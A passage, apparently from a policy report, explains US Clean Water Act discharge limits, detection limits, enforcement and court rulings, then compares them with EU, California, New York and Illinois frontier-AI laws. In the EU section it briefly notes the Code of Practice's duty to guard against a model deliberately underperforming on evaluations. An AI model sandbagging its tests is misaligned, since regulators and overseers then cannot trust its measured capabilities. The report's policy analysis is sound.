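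This is a reasonable argument, since operators rarely optimize for something nobody requires. It is stronger for mercury, where the Mountaineer test is direct evidence, than for arsenic. For arsenic, EPA could point to the bioreactor stage that would follow precipitation, since bioreactors at Allen and Belews Creek removed an average of 31 percent of the remaining arsenic. Otherwise, EPA relied largely on its engineering judgment.

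The argument also means that complying with the limit requires better performance than the data show. If readings are independent, a plant that performs exactly like the model plant and takes one sample a week has about a 41 percent chance of exceeding the daily limit at least once in a year. To exceed the 33.7 limit only one day in a thousand, a plant in the earlier example would have to reduce its average from 10 to about 6.3, or its σ from 0.6 to about 0.42.

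EPA also checks the untreated wastewater. It uses a plant's data for a pollutant only if that wastewater contained enough of the pollutant, typically at least ten times the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure. Otherwise a low reading after treatment might reflect clean or diluted wastewater instead of good treatment. The Wabash River plant failed this test for arsenic and mercury, so EPA left those data out.

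### Concentration and mass

The limits so far cap concentration, the amount of pollutant in each liter of water, while a mass limit caps the total amount discharged. At 23 µg/L, a plant that discharges a million gallons a day releases about 87 grams of selenium daily.

A plant can meet a concentration limit by adding clean water. If a million gallons of its wastewater contained 40 µg/L of selenium, adding another million gallons of clean water would lower the concentration to 20 µg/L, under the limit, but the river would still receive about 151 grams. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore sets the allowance for scrubber wastewater as a quantity, calculated by multiplying the listed concentration by the flow of scrubber wastewater. Water from other parts of the plant does not increase the allowance. Dilution is a practical concern at power plants. When Pleasant Prairie needed water from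 its other operations to meet the limits protecting Lake Michigan, its permit let it discharge treated scrubber wastewater only if enough of that water was available. The permit also set a separate mercury limit for the scrubber wastewater before mixing.

Concentration limits can also penalize a plant for saving water. If a plant halves its water use and still discharges 87 grams of selenium, the concentration doubles to 46 µg/L and the plant is in violation, even though the river receives no more selenium than before. Multiplying the concentration limit by the plant's actual flow doesn't solve this, because the mass allowance shrinks along with the flow. In many other industries, EPA limits the mass of pollutant per unit of production, such as pounds per thousand pounds of product. It derives these limits by multiplying the achievable concentration by the amount of water that a well-run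 plant needs to make each unit. A plant that uses less water than that can discharge at a higher concentration, while one that uses more must treat its water more thoroughly.

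## How discharges are measured and limits enforced

The 2020 limits on arsenic in scrubber wastewater are 18 µg/L on any one day and an average of 8 µg/L over 30 days. They bind a plant once EPA or a state agency writes them into its permit. The plant can choose its treatment system, but the permit specifies where, how often and by what method it must test its discharge.

### From the regulation to the permit

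The Clean Water Act prohibits discharging pollutants into covered waters without a permit. The permit for a coal plant that discharges a million gallons of scrubber wastewater a day would allow up to about 68 grams of arsenic on any one day, and an average of up to about 30 grams a day over 30 days. The limits normally apply at each outfall, where wastewater leaves the plant, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculating NPDES permit conditions* (NPDES is the federal permit program).

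The official also decides how often the plant must sample. *Establishing limitations, standards, and other permit conditions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires reporting at least once a year, with the frequency depending on the nature and effect of the discharge. After its first permit, a plant can stop sampling for a pollutant if it shows that its own activities add none to the water. It must show this again each time it renews its permit.

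### Approved test methods

Laboratories must generally use the test methods that EPA has approved in Part 136 of Title 40 of the Code (40 CFR Part 136). An approved method covers the whole procedure, including sample handling, data processing and quality checks. According to EPA, a numeric limit needs an approved method to be enforceable. But if Part 136 has no method for a pollutant, the permit rules provide that the official specifies a test procedure in the permit.

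The method's minimum level, roughly the lowest concentration it can measure reliably, should also be no higher than the permit limit. Suppose one approved method for arsenic has a minimum level of 20 µg/L and another has a minimum level of 1 µg/L. If the limit falls between them, the plant must use the second method, because the first can't reliably distinguish a discharge of 5 µg/L from one of 15 µg/L. If no approved method can reach the limit, the plant uses the most sensitive one available, and regulators can verify compliance only down to that method's minimum level.

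For some pollutants, the measurement method defines the pollutant itself. "Oil and grease" is whatever a particular solvent extracts from the water, so a test with a different solvent would measure a different quantity. (A score on an AI evaluation similarly depends on the test.) EPA has separate guidance for deciding whether a new method for one of these pollutants is equivalent to the old one.

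### Finding the detection limit

Even clean water gives slightly different readings each time a laboratory tests it. EPA therefore defines the detection limit as the lowest reading that a laboratory can distinguish with 99 percent confidence from that of a sample with none of the pollutant added (a blank). EPA's *Definition and Procedure for the Determination of the Method Detection Limit* (2016) explains how each laboratory determines its own limit.

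The laboratory adds a known amount of the pollutant to clean water, typically two to ten times the detection limit it expects. It prepares at least seven of these "spiked" samples and seven blanks, spread over at least three dates, and puts them all through the full method. It then calculates the standard deviation *S* of the spiked results and multiplies it by *t*, a statistical factor that allows for the small number of samples:

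detection limit = *t* × *S*

For seven samples, *t* is 3.143. Suppose seven samples spiked with 2 µg/L of arsenic give readings of 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 µg/L. Their standard deviation is 0.216 µg/L, and multiplying it by *t* gives a first estimate of the detection limit, 0.68 µg/L. The laboratory makes a second estimate from the blanks by adding their average reading to *t* times their standard deviation. If slight contamination gives the blanks an average of 0.2 µg/L and a standard deviation of 0.2 µg/L, the second estimate is 0.83 µg/L. The laboratory must use the higher estimate.

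A laboratory can't use a statistical test to throw out unusual results, because the procedure is meant to capture ordinary variation. It can exclude results only because of documented failures, such as a cracked vial or a mislabeled sample.

EPA tightened the procedure partly because many laboratories were getting best-case detection limits. According to EPA's *Method Detection Limit*, they tested their spiked samples immediately after servicing the instrument, when all the replaceable parts were new. Laboratories must now run at least two spiked samples in every quarter in which they use the method, and recalculate the detection limit about once a year.

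The 99 percent confidence applies to false alarms. A laboratory can still miss a pollutant that is present, since water containing exactly 0.83 µg/L of arsenic would give a reading below 0.83 about half the time. A US Army Corps of Engineers manual, USACE (2008), describes EPA's detection limit as "essentially a critical value", the threshold for deciding that something is there. Under the manual's simplifying assumptions, the concentration would have to be twice as high for the laboratory to detect it 99 percent of the time. EPA's procedure also doesn't work for tests whose results aren't on a continuous scale, such as bacterial colony counts or tests that report only whether something is present.

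### New methods and laboratory checks

Laboratories can make some changes to approved chemical methods without EPA's permission, for example to cut costs or to deal with substances that interfere with the reading. They must document the change and meet certain conditions. A larger change, or a new type of detector, requires a review. EPA's *Alternate Test Procedures* describes how a method's developer plans a study with the agency and then tests the method in several independent laboratories on several kinds of sample.

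After a favorable review, EPA must still take public comment and add the method to Part 136 by regulation before it can be used nationally. In the meantime, a plant can ask an EPA regional office for permission to use the method at its own site. eCFR's *Approval of alternate test procedures for limited use* requires the applicant to justify the change and supply data comparing the new method with the reference method.

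A laboratory that tests its own spiked samples knows the right answer in advance. EPA therefore also runs an annual study, DMR-QA, in which laboratories that serve major dischargers analyze samples whose contents they don't know. Laboratories that get the wrong answer have to find the cause and correct it. The study doesn't check whether the plant collected its sample on a typical day, so permits require representative samples, and inspectors can enter the plant and take their own samples.

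### Self-reporting and penalties

Plants report their results to the regulator, often monthly, on a form called a discharge monitoring report. Suppose a plant with a steady flow samples once a week and gets arsenic readings of 5, 6, 7 and 16 µg/L. None is above the daily maximum of 18, but the average is 8.5, so the plant has violated its 30-day limit of 8.

If the operator had taken a fifth sample that read 5, the average would have been 7.8 and the plant would have complied. Extra sampling is legal, but the plant must report every result it gets with an approved method, including those from samples the permit didn't require.

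The plant must certify its reports and keep its monitoring records for at least three years. If a violation might endanger health or the environment, the plant must tell the regulator within 24 hours of learning of it and normally follow up in writing within five days. Under the Act, a first conviction for knowingly falsifying results or tampering with monitoring equipment carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

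A plant that honestly reports exceeding a limit is still in violation. Civil liability is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. The statute set the maximum civil penalty at $25,000 per day for each violation, and EPA's inflation adjustments had raised it to $68,445 by January 2025. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for negligent or knowing violations. A plant can't defend itself by arguing that it would have had to cut production to comply. But the Act's "permit shield" treats a plant that follows its permit as complying with the Act.

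Self-reporting makes violations much easier to prove, because the plant has already certified the evidence. The Act also lets people whose interests are affected use that evidence to sue the discharger. They must give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Any civil penalty goes to the US Treasury, but the court can award the plaintiffs their legal costs.

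### Exceptions to the numeric limit

Under the Act's regulations, a plant can claim an "upset" as a defense if an exceptional event beyond its control temporarily pushes it over a technology-based limit. The plant bears the burden of proof and needs operating logs or similar evidence that it was running properly, gave notice and took remedial measures. The defense doesn't cover operator error, poor maintenance or inadequate equipment, and states may choose not to offer it.

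A "bypass" is an intentional diversion of wastewater around part of the treatment system. A plant may do this for essential maintenance if its discharge stays within the limits. It risks enforcement for any other bypass unless the bypass was unavoidable to prevent death, injury or severe property damage, the plant had no feasible alternative, and the plant gave proper notice.

A plant can also seek a variance, a different set of limits, if it differs fundamentally from the plants EPA considered when writing the guideline. Since 1987, the Act has required applicants to file within 180 days of a new guideline and has barred them from citing cost as the difference. This prevents the variance from undoing EPA's judgment that an industry as a whole can afford the technology.

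Some discharges have no national numeric limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, the permit writer uses best professional judgment to set limits on scrubber wastewater that a plant generated before its compliance date. Once the permit writer has set such a limit, a looser national guideline issued later generally does not justify relaxing it when the plant renews its permit.

Construction is the main example of a whole category that EPA regulates through management practices instead of numeric limits. Rain washes mud off a building site, often at several places, and the amount depends on the soil, the slope and the storm. In 2009 EPA set a limit on the turbidity, or cloudiness, of water leaving larger sites. Builders challenged it, and EPA found an error in its calculations, suspended the limit before it took effect and withdrew it in 2014.

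The remaining rule requires builders to control erosion, trap sediment and promptly stabilize bare soil where work has stopped for more than 14 days. These requirements are closer to prescribed techniques than to a performance standard, and a builder who follows all of them may still send muddy water into a stream. EPA had trouble deriving a numeric limit that it could defend for so many different sites. Measurement was probably a smaller obstacle, since a portable meter can read turbidity on site.

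### The pipe and the river

Where technology-based limits didn't protect the water receiving a discharge, many permits added a general condition that the discharger must not contribute to a violation of water quality standards. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 in *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) that the Clean Water Act does not authorize such conditions.

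The case concerned San Francisco's Oceanside plant, which treats sewage and stormwater together for about 250,000 people. Heavy rain can overwhelm such systems and send raw sewage into the ocean. In 2019, regulators added two conditions to the plant's permit. One prohibited discharges that contributed to a violation of water quality standards, and the other barred the plant from creating pollution, contamination or nuisance as California law defines them. The Court called these "end-result" requirements because they made the city responsible for the quality of the receiving water without specifying what it had to do.

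San Francisco mainly argued that permits could contain only effluent limitations, the Act's term for restrictions on the amounts, rates and concentrations of pollutants discharged. Eight justices rejected this, so permits can still include other requirements, such as best practices. The majority accepted a narrower argument, partly because of the word "limitation". Justice Alito wrote that a limitation is a restriction imposed from outside. If a permit sets only an end result, he reasoned, the direct restriction is the discharger's own plan.

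Justice Barrett, in dissent, answered that people often set limitations this way, as when an airline limits the weight of a suitcase without telling passengers what to pack. She is right about the meaning of "limitation", and Alito's definition would cause trouble if courts applied it consistently, because numeric limits on discharges, to which the majority had no objection, work the same way. A limit of 18 µg/L of arsenic also sets a result and leaves the plant to work out how to achieve it.

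The majority's other arguments give a better reason to treat the pipe and the river differently. A plant can measure and control what leaves its own pipe, but the state of a river also depends on the weather and on everyone else who uses it. Suppose five plants each discharge 30 grams of arsenic a day, as their permits allow, into a small river with a standard of 5 µg/L. If the river carries 60 million liters a day, their discharges add 2.5 µg/L. If a drought cuts the flow to 25 million liters a day, they add 6 µg/L, which breaks the standard even though no plant is discharging more. Under an end-result condition, all five might be liable.

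Before 1972, federal officials started with a polluted river and worked backward to the polluters responsible. Alito argued that Congress had deliberately abandoned that approach, and noted that the Act has no method for dividing responsibility among several dischargers. He also argued that end-result conditions would defeat the permit shield, because a discharger could follow every specific instruction in its permit and still face enormous penalties. In a pending suit over San Francisco's other combined plant, the plaintiffs sought $10 billion in penalties.

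Barrett read the history differently. She thought the old system failed because the government could act only after pollution had occurred, and only through procedures so cumbersome that, according to a Senate report, the government brought just one enforcement action before 1970. She thought courts could strike down unfair conditions case by case as "arbitrary and capricious". Alito replied that a discharger's potential liability could become astronomical before such a challenge was resolved.

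The unfairness was also less obvious in this case than in the general argument because, as Barrett pointed out, San Francisco was the only significant discharger at that location. In a statement quoted in Inside Climate News' *Supreme Court Puts Another Limit on the EPA’s Ability to Protect Water*, the city said it was unlawful to punish permit holders for things outside their control, such as the quality of a shared body of water.

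The justices also disagreed about who should work out how to protect the water. EPA said it used end-result conditions when it lacked the information to write more specific ones, and San Francisco had not updated its plan for sewer overflows since 1991. Alito answered that the agency could refuse to issue a permit until it got the information. Barrett objected that this could mean shutting down a city's sewer system.

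Regulators can still protect a river by translating its water quality standard into limits on individual pipes. The permit rules tell officials how to decide whether a discharge needs such a limit. They must consider other sources of pollution, variation in the discharge and, where appropriate, dilution. After the ruling, regulators can no longer leave dischargers to work out those limits themselves. Barrett expected this to make permits take longer, especially general permits, which cover a whole category of dischargers such as construction sites. Alito replied that no permit holder had asked the Court to keep the end-result conditions, and that the home builders had asked it to reject them.

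## What fifty years of technology-based limits show

American rivers are cleaner than they were in 1972, when Congress passed the Clean Water Act. It is harder to say how much limits on industry contributed, because the best evidence covers either overall water quality or the sewage plants that cities built with federal money.

### Did the limits reduce pollution?

*US Water Pollution Regulation over the Last Half Century* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019) summarizes 14.6 million readings from 265,000 monitoring sites. The share of readings that showed water unsafe for fishing fell from nearly 30 percent in 1972 to about 15 percent in 2014. Most pollutants fell substantially, but nitrates and other farm pollutants did not. Over half of US rivers and lakes still violate environmental standards.

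This trend alone doesn't show that the Act worked. Pollution was falling faster before 1972 than after, according to the 2018 version of a related paper by Keiser and Shapiro. Their evidence on causes, in *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2017), concerns federal grants for city sewage treatment. They compared the water upstream and downstream of many treatment plants, before and after each grant. Anything that affects both sides of a plant, such as a drought, largely cancels out. They found that the grants reduced pollution for 25 miles downstream and for 30 years. Making one mile of river fishable for a year cost about $1.5 million.

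Keiser and Shapiro's 2016 outline of their grant study included industrial limits, but their main findings cover only the grants. National limits are hard to study because they usually apply to a whole industry at once, which leaves few similar plants for comparison. Data are also scarce. Large manufacturing plants treated 13 percent of the water they used in 1954 and 30 percent in 1982, but the government survey behind those figures ended in the 1980s.

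There is better evidence that enforcing permits works. Shimshack and Ward, whose work Keiser and Shapiro review, followed about 250 paper mills in 28 states over 14 years. After a regulator fined one mill, that mill and others in the same state reported lower discharges of two common pollutants.

The most direct evidence on a best-available-technology (BAT) limit comes from the same industry. Mills that bleached wood pulp with chlorine released chloroform and traces of highly toxic dioxin. In 1998 EPA issued the "Cluster Rule", which combined air and water standards for pulp and paper mills. Only 96 mills had to meet the new water limits, so researchers could compare them with the rest.

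Gray and Shadbegian (2015), in *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance*, studied about 150 mills between 1991 and 2009. They estimated that, at mills with water limits, the rule cut chloroform releases to air by 99 percent and to water by 96 percent, close to EPA's prediction of 99 percent. Fraas and Egorenkov (2015), in *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Rules Setting Best Available Technology Limits*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that after EPA published the rule, mills with water limits cut their toxic discharges little or no more than other mills did.

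Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Much of the fall in chloroform releases came during the 1990s, before the limits took effect, and the mills the limits would cover had the most chloroform to remove. Comparing average releases before and after the effective date would therefore attribute some of that earlier decline to the rule. Dioxin discharges also fell early, from 70 grams a year in 1992 to about 15 in 1995. EPA expected the final rule to remove another 11 grams, a fifth of the earlier reduction.

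Some mills may have acted early because they expected the rule, which EPA had proposed in 1993. But the public and state regulators were also pressing them to act, and by 1991, 88 of 98 mills in one survey already faced dioxin limits. Gray and Shadbegian suggest that the rule's direct effect may have been mostly "cleaning up the laggards". That is still useful, since voluntary action and public pressure had not been enough to clean up those mills, but it is a much smaller achievement than a 99 percent reduction.

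### Do plants use their freedom?

The pulp mills could have met the water limits in several ways, but nearly all adopted EPA's model technology, which replaced chlorine with chlorine dioxide. Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2014), in *Ex ante and ex post cost estimates of the Cluster Rule*, found that 95 percent of the covered mills still operating in 2005 had switched completely. Of the four that hadn't, three made a type of pulp for which the rule did not require dioxin monitoring, and the fourth bleached its pulp without chlorine compounds.

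Legal caution could explain this. EPA has already argued on the record that its model technology can meet the limit, while a mill that tries something else is strictly liable if it fails. The model technology may also have been the cheapest option. EPA had considered two stricter technologies and rejected both, so mills had little reason to buy them. Data on what the mills installed cannot show which motive mattered more.

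Mills made more use of their freedom under an air rule that EPA issued for the same industry in 2001. The rule let a mill meet one combined limit for particle emissions from its furnaces, tanks and kilns. EPA had expected 48 furnaces to need new or upgraded dust collectors, but only 13 got them. A later estimate put the industry's annual costs at about 30 percent of what EPA had predicted, although it also relied on engineering estimates rather than mills' accounts.

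*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) found a similar pattern in a wider review of 28 studies covering 13 EPA rules. Firms complied differently than EPA had expected under 10 of the rules. Most of these were air rules, however, and many let firms trade allowances or average their emissions. Only two were water rules. Flexibility seems to matter most when a firm can choose where to make its reductions as well as how. A limit on each pollutant at each pipe gives firms less of that choice.

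### Better technology or frozen technology?

In theory, a technology-based limit rewards a firm for finding a cheaper way to reach the limit but not for going beyond it. A firm that does go beyond it may even give the regulator grounds for a stricter limit. The history of pulp bleaching fits this theory fairly well. Morgan and colleagues report US production by bleaching method, in millions of metric tons:

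| Year | Chlorine dioxide only (model technology) | No chlorine compounds | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| 1995 | 9.1 | 0.3 | 17.9 |
| 1998 | 15.5 | 0.2 | 11.4 |
| 2001 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The model technology's share of production grew from about 2 percent to 96 percent in 11 years. Bleaching without chlorine compounds, the strictest option EPA had considered, never came into wide use. Norberg-Bohm and Rossi, in a case study that Morgan and colleagues cite, likewise found that firms preferred incremental changes to radical ones.

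The rule also affected chlorine manufacturers. Snyder, Miller and Stavins found that the share of plants using a cleaner production process rose partly because falling demand for chlorine forced some older plants to close.

It is less clear whether the regulation led to new inventions. Popp and Hafner studied bleaching patents in five countries, and two papers co-written by Shadbegian interpret their work differently. Morgan and colleagues cite it as evidence that regulation produced "substantial innovation", while Gray and Shadbegian cite it as showing that public pressure drove innovation before any regulation existed.

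Uncertainty about a future limit can also discourage investment. EPA's 1993 proposal would have required mills to use oxygen to remove more of the wood's lignin before bleaching. Some companies installed the equipment early, then asked EPA for a reward after the final rule dropped the requirement. Maynard and Shortle found that this kind of uncertainty made it worthwhile for some mills to wait. EPA offered extra time to mills that agreed to go beyond the final limits, but only four took part.

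### How old are the limits?

The age of the limits is the strongest evidence that they can freeze technology. Congress expected EPA to tighten them as treatment improved, and the Act requires the agency to review them at least every five years. But the Environmental Integrity Project (2024), an advocacy group, calculated that the limits for almost two thirds of regulated industries were between 30 and 50 years old.

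*Water Pollution* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the delays. EPA had regulated 58 industrial categories. Between 2003 and 2010 it repeatedly screened these and some possible new ones, but picked only 12 for closer study and chose 3 of those for new or revised limits. EPA had also cut the program's staff by about 40 percent as it shifted its attention to farm runoff and other diffuse pollution.

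GAO found a flaw in the screening. EPA ranked industries by the toxicity of their reported discharges and, for most, considered new treatment technology only if the industry reached the second stage. An industry with a low toxicity ranking could therefore keep an old limit even if much better treatment became available, which makes little sense for limits that are supposed to follow technology. EPA replied that technology data were too hard to collect at the screening stage.

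Lawsuits have often set the schedule instead. In October 1984, two environmental groups petitioned EPA to regulate dioxin, and they sued when the agency refused. In 1988 EPA signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It proposed the Cluster Rule in 1993 and issued it in 1998, and the water limits then took effect as each mill renewed its five-year permit. For some mills, the limits could have taken effect almost 19 years after the petition. Deadlines can slip even after a revision is finished, as the repeated changes to those for scrubber wastewater show.

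### Waste or realism?

Legal scholars have argued about this system since the 1980s. In *Reforming Environmental Law*, Ackerman and Stewart (1985) argued that uniform BAT limits waste money because they ignore that some plants can cut pollution more cheaply than others and that pollution does more harm in some places than in others. Suppose one plant can remove a kilogram of a pollutant for $10 and another for $100. Making each remove 50 kilograms costs $5,500, while having the first plant remove all 100 costs $1,000. Ackerman and Stewart also thought BAT gave firms little incentive to develop better controls. They proposed permits that firms could buy and sell, so that every further reduction would earn or save them money.

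Ackerman and Stewart were responding to Latin (1985), who argued in *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* that critics were comparing how uniform limits work in practice with how tailored rules would work in theory. To tailor a rule, an agency needs to know each plant's costs and how its pollution affects the surroundings. It rarely knows either with confidence, and firms can dispute every estimate. A uniform limit requires less information and is easier to defend in court.

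The pre-1972 system based limits on the condition of the river, and its failure supports Latin's argument. Opponents of the technology-based system that replaced it called the new approach "treatment for treatment's sake", according to Miller, Powers and colleagues in *Technology-based standards*. Miller and colleagues concede that the new system has probably required some unnecessary treatment, but consider it pragmatic because it demands only what someone has already shown to be possible. Wagner's *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000) adds that such standards require all facilities to "do their best", and often don't let them argue that their best is unnecessary.

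According to Fraas and Egorenkov, in *Retrospective analyses are hard*, many people credited the water limits of the 1980s with large cuts in toxic discharges, and in 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act in the hope of repeating that success with toxic air pollution. Few researchers have since checked whether the amendments achieved this.

In *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards in American and European Air Pollution*, Morag-Levine (2024) traces the disagreement to the nineteenth century. German regulators required the best available technology wherever a factory stood, while British inspectors asked for the "best practicable means", which depended on local conditions. In 1872 Britain's chief inspector asked why a manufacturer in an empty part of the country should face the same rules as one in a crowded street. Morag-Levine finds that European air law now leans toward uniform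 limits and American air law toward tailored ones. She links the difference partly to English common law, under which the state was expected to have proof of harm before it intervened. She aims to explain the two traditions rather than judge which works better.

The economic evidence partly supports Ackerman and Stewart. Keiser and Shapiro compiled government forecasts for 240 federal regulations issued between 1992 and 2017. In these forecasts, the total benefits of surface-water rules were 80 percent of their costs, while those of drinking-water rules were about five times their costs. EPA's 2004 limits for meat and poultry plants were an extreme case, with expected benefits of $2.6 million a year and costs of at least $42 million. But the forecasts often leave out health effects and toxic pollutants, and Keiser and Shapiro think the forecasts are more likely to underestimate benefits for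 surface water than for other regulations.

Permit trading has its own problems in rivers. Some watersheds have too few polluters for a working market, and a plant that buys permits instead of cutting its discharge can leave one stretch of river badly polluted. Ackerman and Stewart are probably right about cost, but trading is better suited to pollutants that mix widely than to toxic discharges into small streams.

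### When a performance standard fails

In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns regulators not to treat performance standards as a cure-all and urges them to examine how they will enforce a standard and what side effects it might have. New Zealand's leaky homes are the classic example of how performance standards can fail.

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect on January 1, 1993. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* says the purpose was to encourage innovation and efficiency. The code required outside walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage, without prescribing a method. Builders tried new designs and materials, local councils approved them, and many of the houses let in water and rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of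 NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting liability.

"Undue dampness" is a result that a council inspector couldn't measure in a new house. The damage might take years to appear, and by then builders had put up many more houses the same way. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* blames weak feedback from the councils that applied the code, and adds that insurance and lawsuits failed to identify and price the main causes of leaks. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, concludes more broadly that a performance standard depends on the regulatory system around it.

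*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes how New Zealand adopted a more conservative system in 2004 that was still performance-based. An effluent limit avoids the main weakness of the 1993 code because it comes with a number and a test method, and a plant that samples weekly can discover a failure within days.

### Conditions for success

The successes and failures suggest eight conditions for a technology-based limit to work in any industry. No study has tested them as a set.

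1. Someone can measure the harmful output before it leaves the firm's control, and soon enough for the firm to fix the problem.
2. The regulator decides how to measure it, and firms cannot perform well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did with their defeat device.
3. At least one firm or convincing pilot project already achieves the result, and has enough records to show how much its performance varies.
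4. The industry as a whole can afford the technology, and its members are similar enough to share one limit or a few. Construction sites were probably too varied.
5. Reducing the output does some good at any level, so the regulator can set a limit without knowing exactly how much is safe.
6. Violations are easy to prove, and the expected penalty is greater than the savings from breaking the rule.
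7. The regulator can revise the limit about as fast as the technology changes, and a fixed deadline or the threat of a lawsuit makes it do so.
8. Another rule deals with the harm that remains when every firm complies, as water quality standards do for rivers.

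## What AI safety rules require of developers today

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on how developers must test frontier models and manage their risks. These laws mainly impose management duties, and none sets a numerical limit on how much dangerous output a model may produce or how many attacks may get past its safeguards. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA sets the discharge limit and the method for measuring it, and the plant chooses how to meet the limit. The AI laws let developers choose their safeguards, set their own limits and usually decide most of how the results are measured.

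### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has the strictest wording on testing. It applies to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The requirement for standardised protocols and tools appears to prescribe how to measure, as EPA's approved laboratory methods do, but the article names no protocol or tool. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", a required result for which the article sets no numeric threshold.

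Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (an official technical standard) for these duties, a developer can show compliance by following an approved code of practice. A developer that follows neither must show the European Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. The current code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

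The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open. Developers must run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". They must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The chapter suggests qualifications for evaluators, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience, and says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Developers must normally also bring in qualified outside evaluators, but can go without if they search early and fail to appoint any.

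These clauses regulate measurement in more detail than any US state law does, but they prescribe effort and expertise rather than a procedure. Two developers could follow them faithfully and still use different attacks, tasks and scoring, so nobody could compare their results the way EPA compares arsenic readings from two plants.

The Code's "state of the art" requirement sounds like EPA's best available technology standard, with the advantage that it tightens as the field advances, without anyone having to revise a regulation. But EPA names the technology, publishes the evidence and calculates what the technology achieves. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice", and leaves each developer to work out what that means for its own model. The Commission could disagree with a developer's interpretation, but it would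 have no numerical standard to cite.

The developer also sets the limit. For each main risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It then has to explain why a model at a given tier is acceptable, add a safety margin, and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It can express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". This is a management duty, but it is demanding because the developer has to commit to a decision rule and justify it to the EU's AI Office.

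Two other clauses in the Code are closer to a performance standard and a prescribed technique. The first requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but sets no number. The second lists security measures to protect models from theft, with an equivalency clause that lets developers substitute others that achieve the same objectives. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the chapter sets a minimum standard for risk management that goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter can do that without a numeric limit because most of the improvement would come from better testing and documentation.

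### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

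All of these are management duties. SB 53 doesn't name a test or expressly require outside testing. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and the summary must state how far they were involved. Nothing in the law forbids releasing a model because it is too dangerous.

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. This makes the developer's thresholds enforceable, but it also penalizes developers for setting strict ones. Suppose one company's framework allows at most 1 successful attack in 1,000 and another's allows 100. If attackers succeed 5 times in 1,000 against each model, only the first company has broken the law, although the two models are equally well protected. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to choose loose or vague thresholds. A company can also relax a threshold later, as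 long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York came closer to a performance standard and then retreated. The original text of its RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

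The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits both provisions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The ban on unreasonable risk required a result without specifying how to measure it, like New Zealand's rule against "undue dampness", and courts would have had to work out its meaning case by case. The record-keeping duty would have helped, because tests that outsiders can repeat are a first step toward a common way to measure risk. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

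The remaining requirements are close to California's. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects, and the developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. The amended law still prohibits deployment, but only when a large developer has not filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as the company's name, address and owners.

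Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting January 1, 2028. The law also sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and for publishing the audit reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

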